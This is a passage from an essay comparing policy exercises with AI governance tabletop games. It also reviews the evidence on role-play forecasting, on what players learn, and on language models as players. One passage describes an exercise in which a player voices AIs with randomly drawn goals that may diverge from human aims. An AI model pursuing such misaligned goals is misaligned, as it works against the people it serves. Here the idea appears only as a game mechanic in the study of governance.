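| Models | Small computer models to check the numbers | A technology tree that governs research |
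| Debriefing | At least as long as a full scenario session | A discussion immediately after play |

The difference in purpose explains many of the other differences. Although players may propose any policy they like, Intelligence Rising is closer to an operational game because its message comes from the designers, not the participants. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a tabletop exercise designed primarily for teaching. CSER's first listed aim is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to the audience.

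CSER also wants to study how players think about AI, which brings the game closer to the IIASA tradition. Parson argued in 1996 that participants in such exercises are both inquirers and objects of study. As inquirers, they need some freedom to question and revise the designers' structure. Players of Intelligence Rising have a little of this freedom. Some invent products and organisations that the rules do not provide for, and the designers added a mechanism for computing power because a participant asked for one. During the debriefing, the facilitator reveals any secrets and players can record their disagreement with how the facilitator resolved an action, but unlike in a policy exercise, they can no longer change the result.

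The two methods require very different preparation. Before some of the early free-form games, the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes to discuss the role and the questions that interested that player, a small version of Toth's interviews. For the structured game, the designers did most of the work once and could then run the game dozens of times, whereas IIASA's forest researchers managed five workshops. But the players have no hand in the structured game's scenario, which for Toth would be enough to rule it out as a policy exercise.

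The AI game loses most in adjudication, where one person, rather than a team of specialists, may have to judge AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers in a few minutes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that this is hard. They know of an alternative from military gaming, the "white cell", a group that does much the same job as Toth's control team. Large wargames often have one, but these games last for days and can take a year or more to plan. They think a large wargame on advanced AI, with many more actors, would probably be prudent. Such a game would resemble a policy exercise more closely than their own does.

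Parson observed that a computer model tends either to take over an exercise or to be ignored, a problem that IIASA never solved. The technology tree avoids this problem because every research move goes through it, so nobody can ignore it. But this also means that players must follow the designers' assumptions about AI during play.

### What the makers borrowed

One citation connects Intelligence Rising to the people behind the policy exercise. Avin and colleagues take three conditions for using role-play from Parson's chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996): the outcome should depend on interdependent decisions by several parties, the options should be unclear or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Parson published the chapter the year after he ran the climate exercise at IIASA, and his IIASA working paper from the same year cites it alongside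 Brewer's original proposal and Toth's review of the first ten years.

This debt is documented but small. The conditions help an organiser decide whether to hold a role-play, but include no procedure for running one. Avin and colleagues cite nothing by Brewer, Toth or IIASA and never mention policy exercises. They had also been running their game for two years when they published.

Citing Parson does not imply that Avin and colleagues had read about IIASA's work either. Military gamers also read his chapter. It appears in the gaming anthology of CASL, a centre at the US National Defense University, along with an article by Harvey DeWeerd on constructing scenarios that Avin and colleagues also cite. Parson's chapter gives limited support to a game meant for teaching. A blog summary, *Parson* (2007), quotes him as calling the use of games to instruct decision makers "a much more problematic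 enterprise". Such instruction assumes that the designers understand the essence of the problem better than the people they are teaching. Parson saw more value in using games to stimulate new ideas.

Avin and colleagues also cite the book by Duke and Geurts for the claim that role-play can counteract groupthink. That book's use of the term "policy exercise" throughout may not be evidence of further influence from IIASA, because Duke and Geurts write that their design process draws heavily on Duke's *Gaming: The Future's Language* (1974), which is ten years older than the IIASA method.

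The 2025 study cites no work by Brewer, Toth, Parson or IIASA. It places its game in the traditions of wargaming, especially Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), and scenario planning. It traces scenario planning from Herman Kahn at RAND, the American research institute that did much of its early work for the military, to the oil company Shell, which used it during the 1973 oil crisis. The study does cite Thomas Schelling, who took part in the IIASA meetings of 1985, but the work cited is a 2009 article on climate diplomacy.

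Parson could have been a personal link between the IIASA exercises and Intelligence Rising, because he later worked on AI governance as a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Neither paper on the game lists him as a contributor or acknowledges him, and no document shows that he had any part in it.

Much of what the two methods share comes from older war games. Schelling was promoting crisis games inside RAND in 1964, and the policy exercise grew out of military games of this kind. CSER describes Intelligence Rising as a development of "serious games", which it derives from war games. This common ancestry is enough to explain why both methods have open-ended moves, a human judge and a discussion after play.

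Both methods also divide the future into equal periods, put players in imaginary positions of power and update the world after each round. Designers who want people to make decisions about a distant future without reliable data could easily arrive at these features independently. IIASA may have had an influence that nobody recorded, but the makers of Intelligence Rising trace the game to an improvised role-play in Oxford, and nothing in their account depends on IIASA. The policy exercise is best described as an earlier method of a similar kind, from which Intelligence Rising borrowed one minor element.

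### Other AI exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are the largest series of AI exercises with published reports. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, explain that each scenario presents an acute crisis for US national or economic security that also signals a transition to a world transformed by AI. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads participants through what the crisis means and how to respond.

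*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such crisis. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and had to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that someone had created with AI. The 119 participants were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

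In October 2025 Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 sessions of about two hours each, which used nine scenarios and added up to more than 1,400 player hours. That is roughly 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

Real officials take part in RAND's exercises, and the committee they simulate resembles the settings in which some of them work. In this important respect, RAND comes closer than Intelligence Rising to what Toth wanted. In most other ways its exercises are further from his method. They last two hours, which leaves little time to explore decades of consequences. The players also respond to a single crisis on behalf of one government, which is not the kind of problem Toth had in mind. The format has its own history at RAND, which was already running "Day After" exercises on nuclear weapons and cyber security in the 1990s.

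The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, uses a tabletop exercise in which players represent governments, AI companies and other parties. One player plays the AIs and draws their goals at random, so the AIs may or may not want what humans want. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the teams develop AI as a technology, and a dice roll decides whether it is safe. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027* (2025), its detailed story of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. The exercises also helped the group write that scenario, whereas Toth's organisers wrote scenarios for people to play.

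Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals and AI, adapted this exercise to ask what advanced AI could mean for the animal movement. The organisers first ran the original to learn how it worked, then tried it with a new scenario on animal welfare, and revised it again before a session in Warsaw. They invited people who might influence the movement's strategy and matched them by expertise to roles in government, AI companies, animal agriculture, advocacy, funding and the media. The players negotiated in character for four rounds over three hours.

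Of the AI exercises, this one is closest to Toth's design in its choice of players and roles, and its trial runs are the kind of rehearsal he thought necessary. But Toth wanted months of expert preparation for the scenario, whereas the organisers describe their forecast as amateur.

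## What playing a game can and cannot show

In his chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, Parson considers four uses of games: running experiments, instructing decision makers, prompting new ideas, and combining knowledge from different fields. He doubted their value for instructing decision makers and rated them highest for prompting new ideas. According to the blog summary *Parson*, he thought them unsuitable for most experiments. He found combining knowledge very promising, but few organisers had made it their main purpose.

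His list does not include prediction. But anyone who hears that teams in a game usually race to build advanced AI will wonder whether real companies and governments will do the same. Researchers have tested role-play as a forecasting method by comparing its predictions with real events.

### Patterns that recur in play

An experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. In a complex game this is almost impossible, because each group of players makes different choices in the first round and so faces a different situation in the second. This is less of a problem for a simple exercise, such as a basic negotiation, which organisers can repeat many times.

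The 43-game study of Intelligence Rising relies on repetition without that control. It reports what tends to happen in play, which may have nothing to do with how the world works. A tendency may come from the rules, as with the governments that regulate too late, from the players, as with the Chinese companies that obey Beijing, or from the facilitator. For example, pausing development often led to better outcomes, but the facilitator and the dice decide what follows a pause, so the finding partly reflects what three facilitators believe about pausing.

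Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how much a shared facilitator reduces the value of repeated games. If one person runs several games, their results will tend to resemble each other, and each new game adds less information than a game run by a stranger would. The number of independent games that would be equally informative is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of games, m is the number run by each facilitator, and r is the correlation between two games run by the same person. If r is 0, the games are fully independent and the formula gives n. If r is 1, every game by the same facilitator comes out the same way, and the formula gives the number of facilitators.

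Suppose that the three facilitators divided the 43 games equally, so that m is a little over 14, and assume for illustration that r is 0.3. The denominator is then 5, and the 43 games are worth about 9 independent ones. They would be worth about 18 if r were 0.1, and fewer than 6 if it were 0.5.

The difference affects the precision of any frequency estimated from the games. If an event occurred in a third of 43 independent games, a rough 95 per cent interval for its true frequency would run from 19 to 47 per cent. If the games are equivalent to only 9 independent ones, the interval widens to about 2 to 65 per cent.

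Running more games with the same facilitators would barely help. As m grows, the formula approaches the number of facilitators divided by r, so three facilitators with a correlation of 0.3 could never produce the equivalent of more than 10 independent games. Six facilitators sharing the same 43 games would produce the equivalent of about 15.

Even this calculation accounts only for noise. If every game has the same technology tree, or every facilitator learned the game from the same designers, the resulting bias affects all of the games, and averaging does not remove it. To find it, organisers would have to change the rules or recruit different people and see whether the pattern still appears. The swap of countries in Parson's climate exercise was a crude version of this test.

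### Predicting what people will decide

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining electricity generating business into three. According to Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then working in the country, a private competitor called Contact Energy wanted to know how the new market would behave. Its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The resulting behaviour was so far from what the executives thought sensible that they ignored it. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

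One anecdote proves little, because people rarely tell stories about role-plays that came out wrong. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, therefore compared three methods on six real conflicts, choosing ones that participants were unlikely to recognise and disguising some of them. Everyone received a description of the conflict and a list of decisions that might have ended it. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts. Another 290 people, with no special knowledge, made 207 forecasts using only their judgement. A further 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups, which produced 158 forecasts.

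The role-players read their own role before reading about the dispute. In the two conflicts Green ran himself, they wore name badges, held meetings and private talks, and usually finished within an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast. On average across the six conflicts, 64 per cent of the role-play forecasts matched the real decision, against 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for unaided judgement. Picking from the list at random would have scored 27 per cent.

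Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended the study against its reviewers. Some thought it had too few participants, and one objected that Green had given different groups different amounts of time. Armstrong replied that several features of the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, could take as long as they liked, and knew that Green would publish their names. He also removed one case, about a drug company's board, because the role-play left out the consumers on the other side of the conflict. Without that case, game theory scored 28 per cent, no better than chance, and role-play scored 61 per cent.

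Armstrong was not a neutral judge. Four of the six conflicts, and most of their role-play results, came from his own earlier research, and he had told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. The case he removed was the only one in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. He had a principled reason for removing it, having argued the year before that role-play suits conflicts in which the parties interact, but he applied that principle after seeing the results.

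Other commentators suggested that game theory might work better for some kinds of conflict than others. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, answered that the critics' concerns did not threaten his conclusion, and invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study. He then tested the suggestion himself. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen for their own predictions, and dropped the drug company. The combined results give the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict:

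| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
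| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the new conflicts than on the old ones, but over all eight they were only as accurate as the students who used their own judgement. Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight. If the role-players and game theorists were equally good, role-play would beat game theory eight times out of eight by luck about once in 256 tries. The most common role-play answer was right for seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists' most common answer was right for three. The 77 academics, students and practitioners whom Green and Armstrong asked beforehand had expected the game theorists to do better, with 50 per cent accuracy against 40 per cent for the role-players.

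Green concedes that eight conflicts is a small sample and that there is no evidence the game theorists built formal models, so he tested game theorists' knowledge more than game theory itself. For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was also drawn up after the conflict had ended, so it always included the right answer. Nobody looking thirty years ahead will have that guarantee.

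Acting out the roles seems to be what makes forecasts more accurate. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked forecasters to imagine themselves in the parties' roles without acting them out. The forecasters included 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students. Thinking about the roles did not improve their accuracy, whereas groups of novices who acted out the roles with each other were right 60 per cent of the time over nine conflicts. A structured search for similar past cases does help somewhat, and forecasts made that way were right 45 per cent of the time in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*.

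Green's students forecast decisions well enough, despite Toth's doubts about student stand-ins. In the steel case, Green gave some groups a "natural leader" as chairman and put people good with figures in the financial roles. These groups did about as well as those with randomly assigned roles.

The 62 per cent is not a guide to the accuracy of Intelligence Rising or a policy exercise. Green's players had one decision to make, in a real dispute between a few parties that an informed observer had described. An AI game runs through a series of decisions, each depending on the last, in a world whose technology the designers invented. If a game contained five such decisions, and players got each one right 62 per cent of the time independently, they would get the whole sequence right about 9 per cent of the time, which is still far better than guessing. Green's results support using role-play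 for a narrow question, such as how a government would answer a particular ultimatum next month, more than for predicting the shape of the 2030s.

A forecast can also be useful when the outcome it rates most likely does not happen. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and its publisher, John Wiley. Unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12 per cent, and role-play put it at 42 per cent. Both methods pointed to an agreement, but the contract was cancelled, and only the role-play forecast had given the parties much reason to prepare for that.

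### What the participants learn

In the RAND paper *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, Schwabe (1994) says that gaming is not a method for finding solutions and that a good game produces "increased understanding". Many organisers would agree. The claim is easy to accept because participants usually leave a lively exercise feeling that they understand more, and few organisers check whether they do.

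In *Learning through games?*, Haug, Huitema and Wenzler (2011) examined what policy makers and experts learned from a policy exercise on how to share the burden of future European climate policy. They distinguished cognitive learning (about the problem), relational learning (about the other people involved) and normative learning (about values and goals). One of their tools was the concept map, a diagram of the main ideas of a subject and the links between them. Participants drew one before the exercise and another afterwards, so the researchers could see how each person's picture of the problem had changed. They found limited evidence of learning, mostly cognitive and relational.

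That is a modest result for a method that advocates had been promoting for 25 years as a way to learn. One exercise can't settle the matter, but its participants were the kind Toth wanted. Comparing people before and after also doesn't show what caused a change. Some of it might have happened if the same people had spent the time in an ordinary meeting.

The wider evidence is more favourable but often weaker than it looks. *A simulation exercise for incorporating long-term path dependencies in urgent decision-making* (Järvensivu, Räisänen and Hukkinen, 2021) reviews earlier research on exercises. It cites studies with comparison designs in which exercises affected participants' knowledge of how to respond and their perceptions of teamwork, the adequacy of their training and the risks of their job. It also cites many case studies that report new skills or knowledge. But participants who feel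 better trained may not be, and the review notes that no exercise matches the real event. In many exercises, the crisis also escalates whatever the players do, and the organisers have a template for the right response. Players can learn that template but have little chance to find out whether it is wrong.

Järvensivu and colleagues then ran a half-day exercise in which Helsinki's leading politicians, with senior city experts, faced urgent climate decisions with consequences far in the future. The researchers could watch top politicians make choices together, which outsiders rarely get to see and a survey could not have shown. This is a good reason to run a game even if the players learn nothing.

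None of these measurements test whether a player's new belief is true. If a questionnaire showed that players of Intelligence Rising left expecting AI to advance faster, as the designers hoped, it would show that the game persuades, but the result would be the same even if AI then stalled for twenty years.

Parson has doubts about using games for instruction because the lesson that designers build into a game has to be true, important and lasting. A before-and-after test of opinions tests none of these conditions. Organisers could learn more by asking players, before and after play, for forecasts that can soon be checked, and asking the same of a similar group that only reads the scenario. If the players' forecasts improved more than the readers' did, the players would have learned something about the world from the game.

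The debriefing offers a less formal check. *Parson* quotes him as calling it "an essential component of the learning effect", because participants use it to test the strategies from play against what they know from experience. This check works only if participants know enough to object and are willing to. Senior officials can tell a designer that no minister would behave like that, but students new to the subject usually don't know enough to do so.

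### Ideas that nobody had before

Thomas Schelling gave the best-known argument for using games to find new ideas. He pointed out that no one can list the things that would never occur to them, however careful their analysis or strong their imagination, so an analyst working alone may not know which options are missing. In a 1961 article that Green quotes, Schelling also wrote that no straightforward analysis will produce a complete map of the routes and outcomes hidden in a problem, and that games do generate this kind of complexity.

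An opposing team solves part of the problem. Opponents want to win, so they have a reason to look for moves the other side overlooked, and a planner who would have dismissed an awkward possibility on paper has to deal with it when somebody makes it happen. But opponents have blind spots too. They can add only what occurs to them, which may not be much if both teams read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Toth's suggestion of inviting a science fiction writer addresses this weakness more directly than another panel of experts would.

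The adjudicator, who judges the players' moves, can also wrongly reject a new idea. They have to decide within minutes whether a move they have never considered would work. If they rule that it fails, the other players will probably forget it, even if it would have worked in reality. The risk is greater with a lone facilitator than with a control team like Toth's.

On the other hand, a single game can produce a new idea, while it takes many independent games to estimate how often a pattern recurs. People can judge the idea on its merits afterwards, whether or not the player who thought of it was typical or the scenario was likely. This may be why Parson rated games more highly as a source of ideas than as experiments. It also fits his view that participants should have the standing to criticise the design, since players who can only choose from the designers' options will rarely surprise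 them.

The forest workshops and the climate exercise produced few new ideas, and nobody knows how many of those would have come up if the same people had just talked for three days. Organisers could find out with little effort by writing down every important move they expect before play, sealing the list, and afterwards counting the moves that were not on it. Specialists who had not attended could then say which of those moves were also new to them.

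There is even less evidence that games help people combine knowledge, the last of Parson's four uses, although this use comes closest to what IIASA wanted from the method. The 1995 exercise suggests that games may be better at exposing a failure to combine knowledge than at fixing it. The "China" team distrusted the damage figure, which revealed a gap between what the modellers supplied and what a government would need, but the players could not fill that gap in an afternoon.

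### Language models as players

A language model can play any role in a text-based game, and one person can run a thousand games for less than it costs to bring thirty officials together for a day. This removes one of Parson's main objections to games as experiments. Researchers can start every run from the same position, change a single rule, and see what difference it makes. If the teams stop racing when secret research becomes impossible, then secrecy was causing the race, at least among these players.

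A thousand runs are excellent evidence of how a given model behaves. But when they are used as evidence of how governments would behave, the model has the same place in the formula as a facilitator who runs every game. With a correlation of 0.3 between its games, one model can never supply the equivalent of more than about 3 independent games, however many times it is run. Adding other models raises the limit, but by less than their number suggests if they learned from much the same text. Any belief the models share about how presidents or Chinese companies act will also appear in every run and look like a robust finding.

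Researchers could use Green's method to test whether models can stand in for people, by giving groups of models the roles in a real conflict and comparing their decisions with what happened. His eight cases would make a poor test because their outcomes may be in a model's training data. Green asked his human participants whether they recognised a conflict and excluded those who did, but a model's answer is much less reliable. The test would therefore need unresolved conflicts, with forecasts recorded before the outcome. Green recommended unresolved conflicts in 2005 for a different reason, which was that people had compiled the lists of options with hindsight.

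Models could help more in the search for new ideas, where one good suggestion is enough and a human can judge it. A model might propose moves to a team that has run out of them, or play an opponent with aims that nobody in the room would choose. Being able to rerun a game easily with models helps least with learning, because ministers have to play the game themselves to discover how their plans fail.
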